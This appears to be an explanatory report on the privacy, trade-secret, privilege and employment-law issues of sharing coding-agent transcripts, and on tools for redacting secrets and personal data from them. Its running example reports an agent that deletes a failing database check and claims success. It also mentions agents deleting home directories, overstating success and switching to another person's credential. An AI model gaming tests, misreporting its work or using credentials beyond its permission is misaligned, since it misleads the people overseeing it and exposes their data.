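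Article 5(3) probably requires consent for a filter that runs on the developer's machine and sends the vendor only suspicious sessions, because the filter reads stored information and reports back. A monitor on the vendor's servers would usually be worse for privacy, but it reads traffic already sent there for the model to use. It doesn't access the device again, so the main question is whether it meets the GDPR's requirements. If the local filter warns only the developer and lets her decide what to send, her decision can supply the consent.

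### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

The European Commission proposed changing many of these rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. None of the changes described here is law yet. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, 2026.

| Question | Current law | The Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| What is personal data? | Anything relating to an identifiable person | Same definition, with new rules on pseudonymisation |
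| Can a company read a device without consent? | Only under the two exceptions | More exceptions, including audience measurement and device security |
| Can it train AI on personal data under legitimate interests? | Possible, but it has to pass the three-step test | Yes, with a right to object |

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected this, as the EU's data protection authorities had urged. The Council also wants to allow AI training on sensitive data with new safeguards, which could ease the problem of logs that contain a single line of medical information.

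The Council's position on AI training changed considerably within a few months. In April, the member states opposed a new article that would have authorised training on the basis of legitimate interests, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The October position accepts that basis, as Rudl (2026) explains in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, though he calls it legally shaky. The campaign group noyb had attacked an earlier leaked draft as "digital expropriation" in *KI*, arguing that it put AI companies' pursuit of profit above fundamental rights.

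The exception for device security could cover a check for coding agents that delete the user's home directory, since that protects the user's device fairly directly, but not a study of how often agents overstate their success. Usage counts might qualify as audience measurement, but lawmakers wrote that term with websites in mind, so a vendor shouldn't rely on it.

The European Parliament has to agree on its position before the final negotiations can start. Rudl reported that this was due in February 2027. However, Parliament's talks paused in early December because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv. Anyone designing a collection now should plan for the current rules.

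### What changes in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, and a company usually doesn't need a legal ground to collect personal data. The main limits are state privacy laws, wiretap laws and the company's own promises.

#### California's privacy act

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers businesses whose revenue or data handling exceeds certain thresholds. These businesses must tell people what they collect and why, and people can ask to see or delete their data and opt out of its sale. The law has fully covered employees and business contacts since 2023, so a Californian developer has rights over her employer's copy of her transcripts. Collection must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose, a requirement similar to data minimisation in the GDPR.

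The CCPA is more permissive about reuse by vendors. A vendor that handles data for a business as its "service provider" can use the data only for limited purposes, but under California's regulations these include improving its services and detecting security incidents or illegal activity. A vendor could more easily justify searching for misused credentials under these rules than as a processor in Europe. It is less clear that it could train a general model for all its customers.

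If Solheim lived in California and the shop were large enough for the act to apply, she could ask the shop to delete her data, and the shop would have to pass the request on to its service providers. However, the vendor might not be able to find her data in a stored transcript.

#### Broken privacy promises

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it treats a false statement in a privacy policy as deceptive. In 2021, it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app that had promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts but kept the photos instead. The company had to delete them and the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its Alexa voice assistant, after the government alleged that the company had kept children's voice recordings for years and failed to honour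 some deletion requests.

Changing a privacy promise later doesn't necessarily free a company from it. In 2004, the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' data, then rewritten its policy and applied the new version to data it already held. In 2024, the FTC warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow more use of data could be unfair or deceptive.

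Anthropic extended its retention period for feedback transcripts from 30 days to 5 years. The longer period is lawful for new reports if Anthropic discloses it, but applying it to reports users had already sent, without asking them, would closely resemble the Gateway case. There is no public evidence that Anthropic did this. The same concern applies to Codex reports that users sent while the dialog still promised 90 days.

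#### Wiretap claims

The federal Wiretap Act usually allows someone to record a conversation if one party agrees. California's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act requires everyone's consent and allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Plaintiffs have used it against websites whose chat windows or session-recording tools pass visitors' words to an outside company.

Courts disagree about when such a company is an eavesdropper. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge in California treated a session-recording company as an extension of the website, much like a tape recorder, because it recorded only for the website's use. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), another judge in the same district let a case over Google's AI tool for customer-service calls proceed because Google allegedly could use the calls to improve its own models, even if it hadn't done so.

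Under the reasoning in *Ambriz*, a contract that lets a vendor reuse data creates a legal risk even before the vendor reuses any. Clearly banning reuse in the contract would reduce that risk.

A developer would struggle to bring such a claim over ordinary inference traffic, because she is deliberately communicating with the vendor's model. Solheim's claim would also be weak, since the agent read her details from a stored log rather than intercepting a message in transit. The risk is greater when an agent reads live customer chats, or when a tool passes a developer's conversation to an outside analytics company that neither she nor her employer has agreed to. Consent must also come before the recording starts. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2022), a federal appeals court held that agreeing to a privacy policy afterward wasn't enough. A coding tool that records a session and asks for consent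 at the end would have the same problem.

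## Handling employers' and clients' confidential code

When Claude Code asks the developer at the online shop whether it may share her session, she can agree for herself, but not for the shop or client that owns the code. Many projects also include a supplier's source code, licensed on condition that outsiders don't see it. None of these owners sees the dialog. By selecting "Yes", she could break her employment contract and put her employer in breach of its contract with a client, even if the vendor handles the transcript as promised.

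### Trade secrets and "reasonable measures"

Copyright protects source code whether or not it is secret. Trade secret law can also protect the ideas in the code, such as the method behind a pricing algorithm, but only while the owner keeps them secret. The US and EU define trade secrets in very similar ways.

| | US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | EU Trade Secrets Directive (2016) |
|---|---|---|
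| Secrecy | Others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means | People who normally deal with such information don't generally know it or have ready access to it |
| Value | Economic value that comes from being secret | Commercial value that comes from being secret |
| Effort | The owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret | The person lawfully in control has taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" |

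Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect. In *Rockwell v. DEV Industries* (1991), a printing press maker had given outside manufacturers drawings of its parts under confidentiality agreements, and many copies never came back. A US appeals court still let the company's trade secret claim proceed, partly because stricter precautions would have cost money and slowed the work. By the same logic, code normally stays protected when a company sends it to an AI vendor that has agreed to keep it confidential. Sharing a secret with people who have no duty to protect it ends the protection, as the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

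| How the code leaves | Who owes the company confidentiality | Is it still a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Inference traffic from a business account | The vendor, under its contract | Very probably |
| Feedback bundle from the same account | The vendor, unless the contract treats feedback differently | Probably |
| Personal account | Perhaps nobody, since the vendor's agreement is with the developer | Arguable |
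| Public issue | Nobody | Probably not for long |

For the second row, a company should check whether its contract treats an attached transcript as "feedback" or as confidential customer data, because software contracts often let the vendor use feedback freely.

One developer's use of a personal account probably wouldn't end trade secret protection for the company's code, since the code still isn't generally known. An employer that knew half its team did this and ignored it would have more trouble arguing that its secrecy measures were reasonable. In *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, the lawyer Nealon advises companies that are updating their protections to examine what their agents have permission to do.

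Competitors can read whatever a developer posts in a public issue tracker. A California appeals court held in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004) that posting a secret online doesn't necessarily end its trade secret status if the posting is obscure or brief enough. Deleting the issue within the hour is therefore worthwhile, although automated copies may survive.

### What contracts and regulations can forbid

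A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) usually limits how the recipient may use the information and who may see it, and requires the recipient to return or destroy it when the agreement ends. Many NDAs allow disclosure to "employees and contractors who need to know". A client who signed one in 2022 probably took "contractors" to mean freelancers, not an AI company.

A recent US case concerned similar wording. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a man defending himself in a trademark lawsuit kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own hard drive and gave a Codex workspace access to them. A protective order, which limits what each side may do with the other's documents, required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting confidential material to an AI tool. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that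 on December 2, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay some of the company's legal expenses, but refused to ban AI from the whole case.

The ruling fits how a local coding agent works, because the model can't review a file without receiving its text. It isn't binding on other courts, and either side can still object to it. But a company whose NDA restricts "submitting" or "disclosing" code shouldn't rely on the argument that the files stayed on its own disk.

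Tillman's account had been at Business level or above throughout the case, so paying for a business plan didn't help him. He told Airbnb that he "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". Most companies would have the same problem if a client asked them to certify that every copy of its code was gone.

For a client that wants to allow AI tools on conditions, the order by Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a Colorado employment case, offers usable wording. Confidential material may go into an AI tool only if the provider's contract:

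- forbids it from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model;
- forbids it from disclosing them to third parties, except where the service depends on it and the third party accepts equally strict duties;
- lets the customer have all confidential information deleted on request.

The party using the tool must also keep written proof of these terms. The judge acknowledged that this would rule out most free and cheap tools and so disadvantage people without lawyers.

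Business use of Claude Code would probably meet the condition on training. Deletion on request is doubtful for API customers, who can't delete individual items. A `/feedback` report is harder still to fit, given Anthropic's five-year retention period and vague terms on training. **An account that satisfies a client's conditions for ordinary work may therefore break them as soon as a developer reports a bug.**

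Some courts are stricter. Smith (2026), in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, an article from the legal software company Everlaw, reports that the court barred "open-loop" AI tools for all the material the parties had exchanged. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, one court reasoned that data can't realistically be clawed back from a public AI tool because the tool continues to learn from it. That is a fair description of the risk on a personal account with training switched on, but it is too sweeping as a technical claim. A model doesn't learn from a conversation unless the vendor later trains on it, and the vendor can delete a stored copy.

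For some data, even the owner's permission isn't enough:

- **Health records.** A US hospital needs a specific contract, a business associate agreement, before a vendor handles patients' records on its behalf.
- **Payment cards.** The card industry's security standard generally forbids merchants to keep a card's security code after the payment is authorised, so a saved transcript containing one is a violation in itself.
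- **Export-controlled technology.** Under US rules, letting a foreign national see controlled technical data can count as an export, even inside the United States. A vendor's support engineer could be that foreign national.

### Legal privilege after the 2026 rulings

A code repository can contain legal material, such as a lawyer's memo about a disputed licence. Under US law, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but sharing them with an outsider usually waives the privilege. US law also protects material prepared for litigation, known as work product. This protection usually survives disclosure unless the opponent gets the material or becomes much more likely to get it.

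Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) lists four federal rulings from 2026 on whether using an AI tool affects these protections.

| Case | Who used the AI tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Michigan, February 10 | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work product protected, and using ChatGPT didn't waive it |
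| *United States v. Heppner*, New York, February 17 | A criminal defendant, without his lawyers' direction | Neither protection applied |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, Colorado, March 30 | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work-product protection can apply, but he had to name the tool |
| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, Florida, October 21 | A defendant in a civil case | No blanket protection; the defendant must justify it for each document |

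In *United States v. Heppner*, the government had seized about 31 documents recording Heppner's exchanges with Claude about his defence. Rakoff (2026) held that they weren't privileged because Claude isn't a lawyer, the exchanges weren't confidential, and Heppner hadn't been seeking legal advice from Claude. On confidentiality, Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to train on conversations and disclose them to third parties. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) points out that Heppner had used the consumer version of Claude.

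A footnote in the opinion matters more for coding agents. Heppner's lawyers suggested that some of what he typed into Claude had come from them. Rakoff answered that even if that information was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. An agent that opens a lawyer's memo while searching a repository also sends its contents to the vendor.

Dominguez Braswell reasoned differently about outside providers, arguing that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems and that people with a Gmail account haven't given up all confidentiality. She was discussing work-product protection, though, which is harder to waive. The judge in *Warner* raised a similar concern, writing that forcing disclosure would "nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment", according to the law firm Akin Gump.

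Someone using a business account with confidentiality terms and no training on their data should have a stronger privilege claim than Heppner did, because much of the court's reasoning about confidentiality wouldn't apply. None of the four rulings tested this, and none involved an agent that found a privileged document by itself. Until a court decides such a case, it is safer to keep legal files out of any directory that an agent can read.

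### When the employer collects the logs

An employer can avoid some of these problems by collecting transcripts itself, so that no extra copy goes to the vendor. Claude Code and Codex both support OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending measurements and logs to a server of the company's choice, called a collector. The export is off by default in both. Anthropic documents the following defaults for Claude Code once an administrator turns it on:

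| Data | Included by default? | Setting that adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address of a developer signed in with a Claude account | Yes | — |
| Costs, token counts, tool names, approvals and refusals | Yes | — |
| Time spent typing and reading | Yes | — |
| Text of prompts | No | `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` |
| Text of replies | No | `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` |
| Commands, file paths and other tool inputs | No | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` |
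| File contents and command output, in traces | No | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` |
| Whole requests and responses, with the conversation history | No | `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` |

Turning on the export of prompts also turns on the export of replies, unless the administrator explicitly sets the option for replies to 0. Even the last setting leaves out the model's extended reasoning, so an employer can't use this export to study why an agent did something. Traces, which link each prompt to the steps that followed, must be turned on separately.

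In the online-shop session, the default export would show the developer's email address, six model requests and five tool calls. Adding tool details would show that the agent had opened `config/test.env` and printed part of `logs/orders.log`. The password and Ingrid Solheim's address would normally appear only if the shop also collected file contents or whole requests. **The shop could therefore answer most questions about misbehaviour, and leave out most of the sensitive data, by collecting prompts, replies and tool details but not tool content.** Some sensitive data could still be collected, because a command can include a password and the tool details for an edit can include the edited text. The snippets of tool output in Codex's log events carry the same risk.

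Companies can change these defaults without noticing. LangWatch, a monitoring service, has a setup command that turns on four of Claude Code's content settings because "the content is what makes a trace worth reading". That is true for debugging, but whoever runs the command may not realise they are also deciding what the company records about its staff.

A company can at least control where the data goes. Administrators can fix the destination in managed settings, and Anthropic designed Claude Code to ignore export destinations set in a project's files, so a downloaded repository can't redirect the logs.

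### Limits on monitoring developers

A coding agent's log also records how a developer works, including her questions, mistakes and working hours. European law limits what an employer may do with that record. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), in which a company read an engineer's messages on a work account for about a week, including personal ones, and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts hadn't properly protected his privacy. Among other things, they should have asked whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring went, whether the employer had a good reason to read the content of the messages, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

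For coding agents, notice should therefore be specific. A developer who reads "We may monitor IT systems" won't learn from it that the company stores her prompts. Proportionality means collecting less than the tool can collect. A company looking for agents that misuse credentials doesn't need to know how long each developer spent typing, so it should drop that field at the collector. It can also replace email addresses with codes and look up the name only after a reviewer has confirmed a problem.

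Employers can later use the logs for other purposes. OpenAI uses its own staff's Codex logs to investigate alerts, but also to track internal adoption and see which tools people use. An employer in the EU would have to justify this second purpose separately. Using the logs for performance reviews would be much harder to justify, and developers who expected it would have a reason to avoid the monitored tool.

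In some countries, employers can't decide alone whether to collect transcripts. German works councils, which represent employees, have a right of co-determination over technical systems for monitoring staff, and the courts apply this to any system capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A system that exports a coding agent's transcripts almost certainly qualifies. In 2024, a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see the data. This gives employers a reason to prefer personal accounts, which avoid negotiation with the works council but are the worst option for confidentiality.

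Employers can rarely rely on employees' consent to collect their data. The EDPB accepts consent when refusing has no adverse consequences, as when a film crew records in an office and anyone who doesn't want to appear can use an equivalent desk elsewhere. A developer's agreement to share one session with the vendor could meet that standard if she could refuse without consequences, but consent to permanent logging of everyone's prompts couldn't.

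US employers have more freedom, but some states require notice. New York employers that monitor email or internet use must notify new employees of the monitoring in writing and get an acknowledgment. Giving this notice takes little effort, so a company with staff in several states may as well give it to all of them.

### Rules for the online shop

Suppose the developer wants to send the vendor the version of her session in which the agent deleted the database check and claimed success. The shop could decide who may approve the bundle according to what is in it:

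| What the session contains | Who may approve sending it |
|---|---|
| Only invented data and public code | The developer |
| The shop's own code, without secrets or personal data | The lead of the team that owns the code |
| A client's or licensor's code | The client or licensor, in writing, unless the contract already allows it |
| Customers' personal data | Nobody until it has been removed |
| Legal advice or material about a lawsuit | The shop's lawyer |

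If several rows apply, the developer needs the approval for each one. Her session contains a real password and Solheim's details, so she can't send it as it is. Approvals also have to be quick, because if the team lead takes a week to answer, developers will stop reporting faults or find a way round the rule.

Reproducing the fault on invented data is usually better than cleaning up the real session. Here it wouldn't take long:

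1. Create an empty project with a similar test and a `config/test.env` that has the wrong port and a made-up password.
2. Add a log of invented orders that mentions the correct port.
3. Give the agent the same one-sentence request, with the same model, version and settings.
4. If it deletes the check again, send that session.

Agents don't behave the same way every time, so one clean run doesn't prove much. If the agent deletes the check in one run out of five, the developer needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the deletion at least once, and she can automate those. For a fault that appears once in 500 runs, she would need about 1,500, which makes the real session much more valuable.

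Reproducing a bug also fails when its cause lies in the session's history or on the vendor's servers. Anthropic's bug that cleared old reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a short test project wouldn't have triggered it. In such cases, the team lead could approve sending a redacted extract, or the developer could first send only the version number, the time and a description.

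The shop can enforce most of this through settings. It can disable `/feedback` and the survey's request for transcripts on ordinary work machines, and leave them on in a separate environment used to reproduce bugs. If it still wants satisfaction ratings, Anthropic offers a setting that sends them only to the shop's own collector.

A software company should first block personal accounts. OpenAI does this for its own staff by requiring them to log in to Codex through ChatGPT and use the company's workspace. Claude Code lets administrators list the allowed model providers and stops sessions that would use any other. The company should also block unapproved monitoring services, and tools that save transcripts to a repository that is or might become public.

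These settings work only on machines the shop manages. A developer can still copy a file to her own laptop, and she is more likely to do so if the approved agent is slow or badly restricted. The shop should therefore give its developers an approved account that they want to use.

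## Removing secrets before a transcript is sent or published

Some faults appear only in the real session, so the developer at the online shop may have to remove the secrets from that session before sending it. She can't rely on the vendor's tool to do this. Claude Code's survey masks recognisable keys, but Codex's upload code masks nothing.

Redaction tools use five main methods, often in combination. Two measures of their accuracy are recall, the share of real secrets that a tool catches, and precision, the share of its detections that are real secrets. Missed secrets stay in the transcript, and false detections mask harmless text that an engineer may need.

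### Known key formats

Many services issue keys in a recognisable format. One common kind of Amazon Web Services key, for example, is `AKIA` followed by 16 capital letters and digits. A scanner has a list of such patterns and flags any text that matches one.

*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested two widely used scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, on 400 generated keys of ten types and 700 harmless strings. Neither scanner flagged a harmless string. Gitleaks found 80% or 90% of the keys, depending on how closely they followed the real formats, and TruffleHog found 60%. TruffleHog relies partly on finding related credentials close together, and it found 83% of keys when they were in a realistic settings file.

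Each scanner caught either all 40 keys of a type or none of them, so Gitleaks's average recall of 80% means it recognised eight of the ten types. A company that mainly uses one of the other two types would leak its keys almost every time.

Scanners can also miss a key because of the text around it. Gitleaks missed six types of key when they were followed by a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand. The last two are likely in a coding transcript, because a closing bracket often follows a key in a function call and an ampersand often follows a key in a web address. Mishra tested one version of each scanner, and newer versions may behave differently.

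The database password, `heron-5521-quay`, doesn't match any service's format. Some scanners also look for labels like `PASSWORD=`, so they would catch it in `config/test.env`. But if a later error message contained the password without the label, they would miss that copy.

### Randomness

Generated keys look random, and a scanner can measure this without knowing which service issued them. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

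H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of the i-th distinct character. A string that repeats one character scores 0, and strings with more variety score higher. The scanner flags strings that score above a threshold.

| String | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| `northgate-shop` | 3.38 |
| `config/test.env` | 3.51 |
| `heron-5521-quay` | 3.64 |
| A 40-character commit hash (the ID of a saved code change) | Usually about 3.7 |
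| A random 40-character key of letters and digits | Usually about 4.8 |

Scoring strings by randomness works well for the last string in the table but poorly for passwords that people make up. A threshold low enough to catch `heron-5521-quay` would be barely above the score of an ordinary file name and would also flag most commit hashes.

Scanners therefore tend to use randomness only as a fallback. GitHub Autopilot, a scanner that Mishra wrote and tested, checks the randomness only of quoted strings that have at least 20 characters and no dot. The shop's password is unquoted and has 15 characters, so this check would skip it. The fallback caught some Google Cloud keys that the scanner's format rule had missed, but it tended to flag harmless encoded data. Mishra doesn't report precision and recall for the fallback alone.

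False alarms are a particular problem with coding agents because their output is full of random-looking identifiers. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agent runs, reports a precision of 82% (14 correct detections and 3 false ones) in a test where such identifiers triggered the scanner. It also withdraws an earlier figure of 100% recall because the planted secret didn't have a format the scanner was built to recognise. Anyone who tests redaction with canary secrets, which are fake credentials planted to reveal leaks, could make the same mistake.

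LangWatch's *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* describes a service that looks for known secret formats, then for random-looking strings with a key-like prefix, then for values that the text identifies as credentials, as in "the admin password is ...". The last two checks apply only if the value looks random enough, because LangWatch considers masking harmless text as serious a bug as leaking a secret. The document gives no accuracy figures. LangWatch normally redacts transcripts when they reach its servers, which keeps secrets out of storage but doesn't stop them from leaving the user's machine. Its command for reporting problems redacts locally instead, and can show the user exactly what it would send.

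### The user's own secrets

A developer already knows some of the secrets that shouldn't leave her machine, so she can search for them. In *scan-for-secrets 0.1*, Willison (2026) released a tool that he uses to check his Claude Code transcripts before publishing them. The user gives it the secrets, or commands that print them, and it searches a folder for each one and for common encoded forms, such as the backslash-escaped version used in JSON files.

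An exact search for listed secrets is the most dependable way to catch `heron-5521-quay`. Willison gives no accuracy figures, but the search should find every plain copy of a listed secret, with few false alarms unless the secret is an ordinary word like `test`.

The tool can't find a secret that nobody listed, such as an old password in a colleague's comment, or one in an encoding it doesn't check. In Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, the shop's password becomes `aGVyb24tNTUyMS1xdWF5`. It usually looks different again if a program encodes the username and password together, as is common in web requests.

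The shop could build the list automatically from its `.env` files. But if the tool treated every value in `config/test.env` as a secret, it would also mask the wrong port number that caused the fault. Because the list contains live credentials, the search should run on the developer's own machine.

### Names and addresses

Email addresses and phone numbers have recognisable patterns, but names mostly don't. Tools find names with named-entity recognition, in which a trained model uses the surrounding words to label people, places and organisations.

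Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, compared these approaches on 100 invented CVs containing 900 personal details. Patterns and a search for the applicant's own name caught 88.9% of the details but missed every referee's name, because those names weren't available in advance to search for. Adding name recognition raised this to 100%. The fastest version took about 13 milliseconds per CV, while a typical language model request took about nine seconds, so speed is no reason to leave out name recognition.

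All the designs preserved the 600 job-related terms that had to stay, though Yashwant and colleagues first had to stop the model from wrongly labeling the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. The CVs were short and all had the same layout, and the researchers expect some misses on real text.

As with the referees, pattern matching would mask Ingrid Solheim's email address, but her name would stay in the transcript without name recognition.

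Results from a clean benchmark may not carry over to logs and code. OpenAI measured 96.8% precision and 98.1% recall for Privacy Filter, its model for detecting personal data, on a benchmark whose labelling errors it had corrected. In a test on specialised text, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 54% to 96% after OpenAI trained it on a small amount of data from that field. A company with many transcripts should probably train the model on examples of its own.

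*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 documents, most of them based on real ones. Its score runs from 0 to 1, rewarding models for masking text that must always be removed and penalising them for masking harmless text. Privacy Filter scored 0.58, and the largest general-purpose models averaged 0.71. These scores don't measure recall, so they don't directly contradict OpenAI's results, but they suggest that realistic documents are much harder to redact.

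People aren't fully reliable either. In the same study, 85 participants redacted parts of the documents. On average, they masked 89.4% of the items that must always be removed, such as API keys, and 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on context. Some participants masked nearly all of the context-dependent items and others hardly any. The sensitivity of `order 8812` also depends on context. The shop should decide in advance whether to mask order numbers, because neither a model nor a tired developer will do it consistently without a rule.

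### Asking a language model

A language model can judge from context whether a string is a real secret or a dummy value. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) tested models on candidate strings found by pattern matching in public code, each with about 200 characters of surrounding text. Given a few labelled examples, GPT-4o had 93.3% precision and 94.7% recall. DeepSeek-V3 caught more secrets, with 98.9% recall, but had only 79.3% precision.

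A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reached an F1 score of 98.5% after training on the task. A company can run a model of that size on its own hardware, which lets it redact transcripts without first sending the secrets in them to an outside provider.

These figures somewhat overstate the models' performance. The models only saw strings that the patterns had found, so the recall figures don't count secrets that the patterns missed. Half of the test strings were real secrets, compared with about 15% in the full dataset. At that lower share, with the same error rates, GPT-4o's precision would fall to about 72%. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably do better.

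A model that reads the whole transcript can also catch secrets that have no fixed form. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that existing detectors look for credentials in source code and don't cover those in plain-language instructions or in printed output that enters a model's conversation. If a developer types "the staging password is my dog's name plus 2024" and has mentioned the dog earlier, probably only a language model or an attentive person would notice the secret.

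Models can also follow a written policy about what to remove. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested this with 514 texts and 187 security policies. More advanced models removed more of the forbidden information, but keeping the rest of the content intact remained difficult.

### Proprietary code has no pattern

None of these methods can recognise a trade secret from its form alone. Suppose the agent had opened the shop's pricing code and found a rule that lowers prices by 13% for customers who have abandoned two baskets. A competitor would like to see that rule, but a scanner can't distinguish it from any other code with a number in it.

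*Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (2026) therefore measures leaks of private code separately from leaks of credentials. It counts how many of a project's own identifiers, file names and paths appear in a message to an outside model, and measures how much of the project's code the message repeats. A tool could run a similar check before sending a bundle, which would show how much of the shop's code the bundle contained but not whether that code was valuable.

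In *RedAct* (2026), a language model reads material from the owner of the know-how and lists what to protect, such as formulas, constants and thresholds. A person then removes duplicates, and a second model rewrites the transcript, replacing steps that would reveal the listed items with general descriptions. It keeps the final output, the evidence of tool use and the order of events for auditors. The rewritten transcript is partly a model's account of what happened, so it is weaker evidence than the original in a dispute over the agent's behaviour.

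A cruder but more dependable option is to leave out the contents of whole directories and keep only the file names and commands. The shop could do this with its pricing code, which had nothing to do with the failing test.

### The session before and after

The table shows the sensitive parts of the developer's session, along with two ways of redacting them.

| Original | Numbered placeholders | Heavy redaction |
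|---|---|---|
| `/home/mlind/northgate-shop` | `/home/[USER_1]/[PROJECT_1]` | `[REDACTED]` |
| `DB_PORT=5433` | `DB_PORT=5433` | `DB_PORT=[REDACTED]` |
| `DB_PASSWORD=heron-5521-quay` | `DB_PASSWORD=[SECRET_1]` | `DB_PASSWORD=[REDACTED]` |
| `connected on port 5432` | `connected on port 5432` | `connected on port [REDACTED]` |
| `order 8812 failed: Ingrid Solheim, ingrid@example.com` | `order [ORDER_1] failed: [PERSON_1], [EMAIL_1]` | `[REDACTED]` |

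An engineer reading the middle column can see that the settings file and the log give different ports, which explains the failing test. Heavy redaction hides both port numbers, so the engineer can't see the mismatch.

Producing the middle column takes several methods. An exact search finds the password and the developer's username, a pattern finds the email address, and name recognition finds the name Ingrid Solheim. The shop has to add its own rules for order numbers and project names.

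The numbers in the placeholders help engineers debug by showing which redacted values match. If the log had listed ten failed orders, all from `[PERSON_1]`, an engineer would suspect a problem with that customer's account, whereas ten different people would suggest a general fault. Numbering also helps reviewers detect misbehaviour. If an agent's login with `[SECRET_1]` fails and its next attempt uses `[SECRET_2]`, a reviewer can see that it switched to another credential, possibly a colleague's, without seeing either one. If both appeared as `[REDACTED]`, the second attempt would look like a retry.

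Numbered placeholders identify people consistently only if the system recognizes different forms of the same name. Yashwant and colleagues' system gives "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" and "Andre Kowalczyk" the same placeholder but gives "Andre" alone a new one, so one man looks like two people.

There is little direct evidence on how much placeholders help debuggers. Yashwant and colleagues leave testing how placeholders affect a model's output to future work. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) found that replacing names, emails and phone numbers with placeholders barely affected a method for tracing which agent wrote which text. That is encouraging, but tracing authorship is quite different from finding a bug.

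Sometimes the masked value itself causes the bug. Some programs treat `#` in a settings file as the start of a comment, so a password containing `#` can make a login fail. An engineer who sees only `[SECRET_1]` in the transcript would miss this, but can ask the developer whether the password contains unusual characters. The answer reveals far less than the password would.

### Why catching 95% isn't enough

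If a tool catches each secret 95% of the time, its chance of catching all five secrets in a bundle is 0.95⁵, or 77%. **The bundle therefore still leaks at least one secret 23% of the time.**

| Recall for each secret | Chance of a leak with 1 secret | With 5 secrets | With 20 secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

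This calculation treats misses as independent, but Mishra's all-or-nothing results show that they often aren't. If all five secrets are keys of the same type, the scanner will usually catch all of them or none. A 23% leak rate across all of a vendor's customers could therefore mean that some companies leak nearly every time and others almost never.

Many sessions contain no secrets. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) found that users had pasted a credential into the prompt in 1,059 of 230,935 sessions with a security agent, or 0.46%. This doesn't include credentials the agent found on its own, so the full rate is probably higher. The same secret could also appear many times, as with one GitHub token that appeared 1,023 times across three sessions.

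A tool that judges each copy of a secret separately can easily miss one when the secret is repeated many times. Khan and K S found an average of roughly forty copies per credential. If a tool had an independent 95% chance of catching each of forty copies, it would miss at least one 87% of the time. Once the tool catches one copy, it should search the whole transcript for that exact value.

Combining methods also helps. If two methods each missed 5% of secrets independently, together they would miss only 0.25%, and a bundle with five secrets would leak at least one about 1% of the time. Format rules combined with randomness checks let through far more than that, because both tend to miss short, human-chosen passwords. Format rules combined with a search for the user's own secrets should do better, since the two fail for different reasons.

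### Two public datasets as tests of publication

Once a transcript is on the internet, nobody can reliably recall it, whereas a vendor can delete a feedback bundle. In its *Hub documentation*, Hugging Face tells users to review and redact transcripts before publishing them, or to keep them private if unsure what they contain. For one agent, Pi, it recommends a tool that redacts known secrets, runs TruffleHog and a language-model review, and uploads only the sessions that pass. Anyone publishing raw logs should also delete the encrypted reasoning blocks, which researchers found in 2026 could expose private data.

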